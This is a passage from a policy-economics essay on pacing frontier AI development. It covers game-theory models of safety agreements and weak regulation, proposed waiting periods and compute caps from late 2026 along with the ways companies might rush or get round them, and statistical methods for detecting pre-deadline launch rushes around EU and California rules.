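d < 1 − 1/s

Each developer has a stronger temptation than the pair does, because cutting corners against a careful rival wins the whole prize. If the rival is equally likely to do either, cutting corners pays when

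d < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between those limits, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to cut corners.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree to be careful. The agreement holds only if both sign, and anyone who signs and cheats is slowed down. In a simulated population of 100 developers who copy whoever is doing well, there is less corner-cutting between the two limits than when punishment doesn't depend on an agreement. Developers who sign stop being careful if their opponent refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. Below 33 per cent, developers can decline to sign and take risks without being punished, which is a good result in the model. If punishing a cheat harms the punisher too much, some developers sign and cheat.

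The model supports agreements that depend on rivals' behaviour, like Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, only if somebody can detect and punish a breach. AI mostly lacks such enforcement. In the model, a disaster also harms only the developer who caused it. Risk-taking is therefore acceptable with up to a 33 per cent chance of disaster, which would be absurd if the disaster could kill members of the public. Counting harm to outsiders would leave developers much less room to opt out.

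### When a weak law backfires

A weak safety law can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

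In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
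| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The minimum of 0.49 is slightly below what the companies would achieve without any law, but it still changes the developer's behavior. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the safety work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak rule of this kind that lowers safety, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

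Rules for both companies double the safety level and raise both companies' profits. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25. The specialist's profit would rise to about 0.313, while the developer's would fall to 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The developer would expect this and refuse to go first. The law solves this time-inconsistency problem by removing the specialist's option of doing less, so both companies have a reason to ask for the law.

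These results assume that everyone obeys the law, that customers pay for safety, and that safety is a single quantity that one company can increase by building on another's work. The last assumption is doubtful for the worst risks, since a hospital software firm can't do much about a thief stealing the original model's weights. The analysis also leaves out competition between developers, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Still, the results give regulators a reason to be careful about setting a low minimum safety standard for companies that adapt AI models while leaving the original developers to voluntary policies.

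## Announcing a slowdown of frontier AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two main worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger. By the end of November, he and others had turned the idea into numerical proposals.

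It is awkward to announce a slowdown in advance, because developers can spend the notice period doing the research that the rule would restrict.

### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this kind of speed limit one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and would not by itself stop a company from selling them.

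Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), but safety research can start at once. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic.

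Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said it had helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

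The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would instead limit how much computing companies use for research. That summer, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. It also suggested making companies wait until a model is at least nine months old before using it for AI research.

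Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later proposed a looser limit for the Project, a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027. In their hypothetical example, a company without a cap spends 64 per cent on this research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. When the Project published its summer proposals, its members' median estimates of when AI would fully automate software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. On the earlier estimates, the limits would start too late for the period when they are most needed.

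### How much delay to expect

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the Project's model of AI progress to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for the 15 per cent cap.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
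| 14-day wait | Companies keep it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 per cent research cap | Begins in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

Lifland's figures are medians, and the range of plausible outcomes is wide. The waiting period has a modest effect because companies can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this explanation for their own results from the Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Delays to later milestones are probably longer because each generation of models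 starts helping with research late, and the lost time adds up.

The estimate is only two or three days for a six-week training delay because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models while the big run waits. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both the estimate and Amodei could be right, since a product that launches six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the company's research has barely slowed.

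All these estimates depend on the Project's view that AI will greatly speed up AI research. There is some evidence for this at Anthropic, where METR estimated that models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. If the effect is small, a waiting period will delay progress less but also cost companies less, which makes the waiting period easier for sceptics to accept.

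### Getting round a waiting period

Lifland calls it generous to assume that every small improvement would trigger a wait. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could improve its model in steps too small to count. If a gain of 5 points on some capability test triggered the wait, a company could introduce five versions, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting.

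annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a good answer to this. The regulator would compare each version with the last model that had completed its wait. The second version in the example would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait. The clock would start when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the company couldn't later claim that it had finished training earlier.

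A law also has to deal with models that already exist when it takes effect. If it exempted them, a company that finished training one day before then could gain 90 days of research with its best model. Under the Project's nine-month rule, which depends only on a model's age, finishing a day early would gain the company one day. This is a strong reason to base the rule on age, with no exemption for existing models.

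Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to believe than a voluntary 90-day wait would be. In the earlier toy case, a company could credibly hold back a very valuable model for up to 6.7 weeks on its reputation alone. If using such a model for research is worth as much as selling it, 14 days is well within that limit and 60 days is over it. The longer wait probably needs a law. But Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, so it could end it without breaking a promise.

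### Rushing before a limit on research computing

A cap on research computing gives companies more to gain by hurrying. Suppose a company spends 50 per cent of its computing on research and learns that a 5 per cent cap will begin in six months. It raises the share to 80 per cent until then. To do the same amount of extra research under the cap, it would need

(80 − 50) × 6 ÷ 5 = 36 months

By rushing before a cap like this takes effect, a company could gain up to six months' worth of capped research for each month of notice. If the cap came with the 18 months' notice in the SAFE AI Act draft, the company could gain up to nine years' worth.

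The true gain would almost certainly be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the company's fleet of chips stays the same size. If the fleet doubles every year, 5 per cent of it soon supports much more research, and the 36 months fall to about 18.

Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to computing, because researchers need time to think of experiments and learn from the results. Suppose research output grows with the square root of computing. Going from 50 to 80 per cent then raises output by only 26 per cent, while going from 50 to 5 per cent lowers it by 68 per cent. Even with a fixed fleet, the extra output from six months of rushing equals about five months of capped research. There is some reason to think computing isn't the only constraint. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used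 in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. That makes rushing less valuable, but it also makes the cap less effective.

The company may also be unable to add 30 percentage points. If it already uses 64 per cent of its computing for research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, it can add only 16 points to reach 80, and the 36 months become 19. Raising research from 50 to 80 per cent also means cutting the computing for everything else by three-fifths. If sales fell in proportion, a company with Anthropic's July 2026 revenue would lose almost $20 billion in six months, and some customers would not return. A rush of a few weeks therefore seems more likely than one of six months.

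A company could still choose work that keeps its value. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data to use later. For example, a model could write millions of worked solutions to programming problems, and the company could store the good ones until it had the computing power to train on them. The data would be more like trucks bought before an engine standard than electricity generated before a pollution limit, because it could be used later, but it would lose value as better models became able to write better solutions.

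Rushing could be worth more than the calculation suggests if it produced a model that made later research more efficient, because the company would then get more from every hour of capped computing. A waiting period would delay that gain by keeping the new model out of research for a while. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more benefits in the long run.

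### Designs that leave less to gain

A government can reduce rushing by giving less notice or by restricting research during the notice period. The table shows how much research the company in the example could do in the six months after the announcement, measured in months of research at the 5 per cent cap.

| Design | Research share over the six months | Total, in months of capped research |
|---|---|---|
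| Cap begins after six months and the company rushes | 80 per cent throughout | 96 |
| Immediate freeze at the current share, cap after six months | 50 per cent throughout | 60 |
| Limit that tightens every month | 50, 41, 32, 23, 14 and 5 per cent | 33 |
| Cap begins after one month and the company rushes | 80 per cent for one month, then 5 | 21 |
| Immediate cap | 5 per cent throughout | 6 |

One month's notice allows less research, even if the company rushes, than a six-month freeze that the company obeys perfectly. But a month is very little time to appoint auditors and agree on what counts as research.

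A freeze needs less preparation than the full cap. The government could hold each company to its average research share over the three months before the announcement, which each company should be able to calculate from its own records. The Project would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, perhaps by requiring companies to use all their computing for outside customers or leave it idle. It thinks the US government could set this up quickly and then let training resume once better rules were ready. Companies might still rush if news of the pause leaked.

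Another option is to deduct any research computing above the old 50 per cent share after the announcement from the company's later allowance. In the example, the extra 180 point-months (30 points for six months) would use up the whole 5 per cent allowance for three years. A company that believed this would not rush, but it might not believe it, because a government may be reluctant to shut down a leading company's research for three years, just as Kydland and Prescott's government was reluctant to leave the flood plain unprotected. A large fee for each unit of excess computing would be more credible.

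A limit that tightens every month seems the best compromise. It includes a freeze from the first day and gives companies time to move chips to other work, but they may expect the government to stop tightening it halfway. The Project suggests a gradual approach for its safety minimum, starting at around 5 per cent and rising to 25 per cent once the rules work, though the aim there is to correct mistakes rather than prevent rushing.

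All these designs depend on knowing what companies use their chips for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs audited reports of computing use, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to game, and would combine them with safety tests and speed limits.

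The starting point matters most for a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one the SAFE AI Act draft would allow. If a law measured growth from the day the limit began, a company that rushed beforehand would start from a higher level and keep that advantage. Measuring from the day of the announcement would remove most of it.

A government can also increase safety research without giving companies a reason to rush. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. Doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is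 still terrible, and the figures depend on how well safety research works in the model. But if they are roughly right, a government could begin with this measure while it prepares a cap.

### Preparing now and acting later

People who agree that rapid AI progress may be dangerous still disagree about when to slow it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It is much less sure how far automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. IFP therefore proposes setting thresholds now and shifting computing and talent away from risky research only if companies cross them.

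The best reason to wait is that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth to prevent a danger that might not appear. Preparing for one is still worthwhile, because frightened politicians may act regardless. Leicht expects them to want a slowdown soon and, if nobody has worked out a good method, to shut down one or two laboratories or ban new model releases.

The Project replies that the moment to act may never come. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has passed the first. Companies that know the threshold can also respond as their models approach it, by doing the research it would restrict or by testing less thoroughly so that the models appear further away.

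Gan's results also weaken the case for waiting, at least for spending on safety. Among the simple rules Gan tested, committing to a fixed share of spending before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. The Project also wants companies and the government to test its proposals now, and in the summer its members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively right away. Starting audits and setting a small safety minimum would suit both sides.

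### Pausing at once

By December the Project had taken a firmer position. Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If that is right, a delay of a few months would not be nearly enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's approach to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

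An immediate pause would also leave companies no time to rush, provided that nobody leaked it.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he leaves that judgement to the company. The Project estimates that Chinese developers, who are four to eight months behind, would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods.

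Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down. It has about nine times as much AI computing power, and this advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack's argument is fairly convincing for a slowdown of several months. It is weaker for one lasting many years, because China would have time to build more chips or obtain them abroad. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long is necessary, but accepts that it would probably need an international agreement.

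### The jump after a pause

Another objection is that progress might jump when a pause ends. Leicht considers it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. An older forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, describes how the jump could happen. In its model, rapid progress begins when AI reaches a fixed level of ability, which depends on spending and the efficiency of hardware and software. If developers stop improving software but keep buying chips, they eventually reach that level with more chips and more software improvements still to find. They can then run a huge number of AI systems as researchers, which find those improvements quickly.

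In one version of this model, tripling the rate at which companies increased their spending beforehand roughly doubled the top speed of later progress. The post argues that a pause in software research would have a similar effect. Some of its numbers are arbitrary, and it warns that it may be wrong in important ways.

The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose a government caps research at 5 per cent of a company's computing for a year, and the company's total computing doubles in that time. If the government then lets research return to 50 per cent, research computing immediately rises tenfold, to twice its level before the cap.

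But the jump shouldn't make dangerous AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. On any given day, developers who had paused would have about the same chips as if they had carried on, and fewer discoveries. The danger is that later stages would go by faster, leaving less time to notice a problem and respond. A pause could still be worthwhile if people used it to improve security and safety research, but not if they only waited, particularly since the Project itself thinks time is more valuable later, when AI can help with the safety work.

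The Project takes the jump seriously for long international agreements, because their collapse could leave a lot of computing available for a sudden race. It has proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's computing if that happens. For a shorter domestic cap, the government could raise the limit in steps. If it allowed 5, 10, 20 and then 40 per cent, with three months between steps, research computing would slightly more than double each time because the fleet would also be growing. It could also stop at 10 or 20 per cent if safety tests went badly, which would be much harder after a tenfold jump.

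## Checking whether developers rushed or waited

To tell whether a developer rushed or waited after a government announced a rule, a researcher needs an estimate of when the developer would have launched its model without the rule. Release dates alone aren't enough, because companies launch models for many reasons, and a launch in the last week before a deadline may have been planned for months.

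### A peak before the date and a dip after it

Rushing makes launches happen earlier but doesn't add any, so a peak before the date should be followed by a dip of about the same size. American truck sales followed this pattern in 2007. If no dip follows, the peak probably has another cause, such as a technical advance that several companies made at once. A dip without an earlier peak suggests that the rule is slowing launches.

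Suppose developers would normally launch eight models in the two months before a rule takes effect and eight in the two months after, but they rush four of the later launches to beat the date. The counts become 12 and 4. Comparing only those counts would suggest that the rule cut launches by two-thirds, though it prevented none. The baseline should therefore come from well before the announcement, and the count should continue until launches recover.

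Researchers should also choose the length of the period before they look at the data. In the truck study, changing the period could more than triple the estimated surge.

### A place or product the rule doesn't cover

A peak may simply reflect the time of year or the state of the industry. To account for this, researchers can look for a similar peak in a place or product that has the same influences but isn't covered by the rule.

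Comparing places is a poor way to detect rushed AI launches, because companies often launch a model everywhere at once. If OpenAI hurried a launch to beat a European deadline, Americans would probably get the model early too, and the comparison would show no difference. The method is much better at detecting delays, when a company launches a model in America and holds it back from Europe.

Models that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather normally fall outside the EU's duties for general-purpose AI, so they could be used as a comparison group. But their developers may release them on a different schedule. Releases could also be compared with those in the same weeks of an earlier year, although the industry changes a lot in a year.

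### Clustering below a threshold

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews a method tax economists use to measure threshold avoidance. The method uses points where incentives change abruptly. At a "kink", such as the start of a higher tax band, each extra pound earned is taxed at a higher rate. A "notch" is a line where the total tax bill jumps as soon as someone crosses it. A compute threshold is a notch, since one more operation can bring a full set of duties.

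To apply the method, a researcher would group models by training compute, fit a smooth curve to the groups far from the threshold, and extend the curve across the threshold to estimate how many models would be there without the rule. If the curve predicts 10 models just below 10²⁵ FLOP and 9 just above, but the actual counts are 15 and 4, the five extra models below the threshold match the five missing above it. If the counts are 15 and 9, avoidance is a less likely explanation, because no models are missing above it.

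The groups would have to be wider than the EU's 30 per cent margin of error. The figures companies report could also cluster even if their actual training runs don't, as happened with headcounts in France.

### When people began to expect the rule

Companies respond to what they expect, so counting from the date a rule begins to apply may start too late. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. The caps made medicine less financially risky, and the number of doctors in the most-sued specialties began to rise before states adopted the caps.

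When this early rise was ignored, the caps appeared to increase the number of doctors by 1.1 per cent. When Malani and Reif treated the rise as anticipation, the estimate grew to between 1.5 and 2.6 per cent. The first estimate was too low because the "before" years already included part of the effect.

Another possible explanation for the early rise is that something about the supply of doctors led states to pass the caps. Malani and Reif offer no test that cleanly separates this from anticipation, but they make a reasonable case for anticipation. States usually limit doctors' liability when doctors are leaving, and here their numbers were growing. Most of the caps covered every industry, and well-known cases outside medicine, such as a $2.7 million award to a woman who spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself, prompted many of them. Doctors could also have seen the caps coming. Pennsylvania's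 two largest local newspapers published 84 articles mentioning "tort reform" in the four years before the state adopted its cap in January 1997.

In AI, a burst of launches may easily be the cause of a rule rather than a response to it, because governments often write rules when the technology is moving fast. A study that ignores how developers respond to advance notice will also understate the rule's effect if they prepare early and overstate it if they rush, as in the example where launches fell from 12 to 4.

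### Releases around 2 August 2025

The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and some people expected a rush. On 1 August, *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (VasuGPT, 2025), a post in a small newsletter, predicted that OpenAI would very likely launch GPT-5 "in the next couple of days" because of the deadline. It also attributed the busy summer to the deadline.

These are the main releases in the five weeks on either side:

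| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer | Distance from 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI | 24 days before |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 22 days before |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu, China | 5 days before |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 3 days after |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 5 days after |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | 19 days after |

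Most of the dates come from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper with a calendar of flagship releases. Developers' model identifiers, the names programmers use to call a model, provide a check on these dates. GPT-5's identifier, listed in *PieArena* (2026), contains the same date that the calendar gives for its release.

The calendar omits Claude Opus 4.1, so its date comes from the model identifier in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026). Identifier dates can be earlier than the launch. Claude Opus 4's identifier, for example, is dated 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released the model. If Opus 4.1 also launched after its identifier date, its release was even further past the deadline.

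Releases show no peak before 2 August and no dip after it. The calendar alone lists three releases in the five weeks before that date and two in the five weeks after, the same numbers as in the same weeks of 2024, when developers had no such deadline.

The two launches just after the date are more informative than the totals. A company that badly wanted the exemption could probably have launched three or five days earlier. The launch-timing model, using a frontier developer's costs, predicted that developers would move only launches within about two days of the date, so these launches fit the view that compliance costs matter little to the largest companies. But we can't tell from a release date whether OpenAI aimed for 1 August and failed to finish in time.

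GLM-4.5 looks most like a rushed launch because it came out five days before the duties began, but its Chinese developer may not have been thinking about Europe. A year later, the Irish research group AIAL looked for the training-data summaries that the law requires and found one from only one Chinese company, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

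### Why the deadline may have mattered little

The Commission can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but in the summer of 2025 the risk of such fines was still a year away.

Some companies may also have doubted the date, although it had been public since at least June 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Business leaders later asked for a two-year "clock-stop", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* also described talks among member states and EU institutions about postponement. A researcher following Malani and Reif would count press articles about postponement each week, then check whether launches sped up as a delay became less likely.

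The EU's definition of a model may have removed much of the reason to hurry. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run, and any further development by the same company counts as part of the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o (May 2024), as SemiAnalysis reported, it could have argued that GPT-5 was legally an old model, exempt until August 2027 whenever it launched. Anthropic might have said the same of Opus 4.1 if it was an update of Opus 4. These arguments might not have succeeded. The guidelines also appeared only on 18 July, so a company that rushed earlier in the summer would not have known about them.

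Product cycles and competition can also cause releases to cluster. OpenAI's chief executive had already promised GPT-5 for the summer. If it had come out on 31 July, many people would have taken the date as proof that OpenAI rushed to release it before the EU's rules applied, although the earlier promise would have explained the timing just as well.

### How many launches it takes

Even without these complications, six launches are very few. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, an average of about eight every two months.

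If launches happen independently at a steady average of λ per period, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k launches:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

With λ = 8, the chance of 13 or more launches is 6.4 per cent, and the chance of 14 or more is 3.4 per cent. Researchers usually doubt that chance is responsible only when this figure is below 5 per cent, so they would need about 14 launches, 75 per cent more than normal. If rushing added four launches to the usual eight, this test would detect it only about one time in three.

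The test is more sensitive if it also counts the dip in launches after the date. If 16 launches fall in the four months around a date, and each is equally likely to land on either side, the chance of 12 or more coming before it is 3.8 per cent. Bringing four launches forward is enough to turn an even split into 12 before and four after, because each one adds a launch to the first period and removes one from the second.

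By the same reasoning, all six launches in the summer of 2025 would have had to come before the deadline to suggest rushing. If each launch were equally likely to come before or after it, the chance of all six coming before would be 1.6 per cent, and the chance of five or more would be 11 per cent. Three came before and three after, which is also weak evidence against rushing. If the deadline had made each launch twice as likely to come before it as after, three or fewer would still have come before it about a third of the time.

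These calculations probably underestimate how much evidence is needed, because AI launches aren't independent. When one company's launch prompts another's, clusters appear more often than the Poisson formula predicts. Researchers could include smaller releases to get more data, but a minor update may not count as a new model under the rule.

### Rules that slow launches in Europe

The evidence that regulation delays launches is stronger than the evidence that it hurries them. GovAI compared the availability of 375 releases from June 2018 to May 2026 across the United States, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

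Across the two places, GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although programmers could use it through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans.

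Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between 7 and 11 per cent probably has more to do with how regulators apply them. GovAI points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place.

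The reasons are less certain than the delays, because companies benefit from blaming a law they want changed. Many European policymakers believe that American technology companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank. The companies say they are being careful. A public statement that a launch is waiting for legal advice wouldn't show which explanation is right.

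GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any launch, but its data cover only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI and none of the period when the Commission could enforce them. The study also doesn't test whether developers acted in anticipation of rules. Its data start a month after the EU's main data protection law began to apply in May 2018, so they can't show whether developers rushed to launch before that law applied.

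The study affects how to read a dip in launches after a date, because a rule may be slowing launches even if nobody rushed. With eight launches, an 11 per cent fall is about one launch, so a check based on a few months of release dates would almost certainly miss it.

### California's January 2026 date

Nobody seems to have published a similar check for California's SB 53. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all. In the finance paper's calendar, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released four flagship models between 12 November and 11 December 2025, then none until 5 February 2026, 56 days later. At first glance, this looks like a rush to release models before the law took effect.

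A winter lull looks normal, since the previous winter's gap was longer even without such a law. Google released Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, and the calendar lists nothing more from these companies or Meta until Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, 75 days later.

The burst of releases before the lull was bigger in 2025, with four instead of two in the same 30 days of the year. But if two is normal, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven. OpenAI also hurried one of the four, GPT-5.2, after Google released Gemini 3. Launching early would have spared these companies few of SB 53's duties, since most apply to the developer as a whole, regardless of when it launches a particular model.

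### Signs of waiting

Waiting leaves less evidence than rushing, but required documents can reveal it. Since August 2025, EU developers have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. By 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 summaries, many of them recent additions, and thought that about 20 more were missing. This suggests that some companies waited until the fines took effect, a year after the duty to publish.

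The count of 20 missing summaries may be too high, because AIAL found some summaries only by accident, on pages unconnected to the model. A better test would compare the day each summary appeared with the day its model went on sale. If many models from autumn 2025 had no summary until July 2026, that would be hard to explain as anything but waiting.

Researchers can also look for preparation in public repositories. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million descriptions of changes on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets. After removing false matches, they found fewer than 1,600 records that mentioned the AI Act. The mentions were mostly about who was responsible for complying rather than how they complied.

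The researchers expected developers to start reacting once fines became possible, so they ended their collection a month later, on 2 September 2026. The low total is only weak evidence that developers ignored the Act before fines became possible. Most of these repositories' developers probably have few duties under the Act, and a developer can comply without mentioning it. A monthly count beginning in 2024 would show whether mentions rose when the duties began, when fines became possible, or not at all.

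### Records to collect beforehand

A regulator could avoid much of this guesswork by asking large developers for a few records before it announces a rule.

| Record | What the regulator could find out |
|---|---|
| Planned launch dates and every revision | Whether a launch moved, and by how many days |
| Start and end of the main training run, and the base model used | Whether the company also hurried training, and whether the product is legally new |
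| Tests planned, tests completed and days spent on each | Whether the company saved time by testing less |
| Date of first sale in each country | Whether the product qualifies for an exemption |
| Spending and staff time on compliance each quarter | Whether the company prepared or waited |
| Later changes to exempt systems | Whether the exemption still fits the product |

Planned launch dates would do most to solve the small-numbers problem, because the regulator could compare each launch with its own plan. Suppose companies normally launch ahead of plan one time in five, and eight launches are planned for the weeks after a deadline. Without a rush, the chance of five or more coming out early would be about 1 per cent. Eight launches would therefore be enough for a fairly confident answer, provided the regulator also checked whether a rival's launch had prompted companies to launch early.

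The regulator has to collect companies' launch plans before anyone expects the rule. If it starts asking only when it is considering a deadline, companies can guess that one is coming, as landowners could guess that restrictions were coming when they learned that officials were mapping woodpecker habitat. Asking every quarter avoids this and makes it harder for a company to move a launch forward and then claim that it had always planned the earlier date.

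Companies will worry about leaks, since a launch schedule is valuable to rivals. They could give the regulator a hash of the schedule each quarter and hand over the schedule itself only after the launch. The hash would prove that the company hadn't altered the schedule. The regulator should accept only one hash per quarter from each company, or a company could file hashes of several schedules and later reveal whichever schedule looked best.

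Testing records help regulators judge safety as well as measure rushing. If a company usually tests its models for 60 days but tested one for only 35 just before a deadline, the regulator has a reason to examine that model first. If the company still tested for 60 days and saved time on marketing instead, the rush probably did little harm.

The log of changes to exempt systems has to continue as long as the exemption lasts. It should record the date and purpose of each update and whether the vendor replaced the underlying model. A regulator could then compare exempt products with newer ones that have to comply. If vendors update the exempt products much less often, they may be holding back improvements to keep the exemption. If an exempt hiring tool has had three new underlying models in two years, it is probably a new product sold under the old name.
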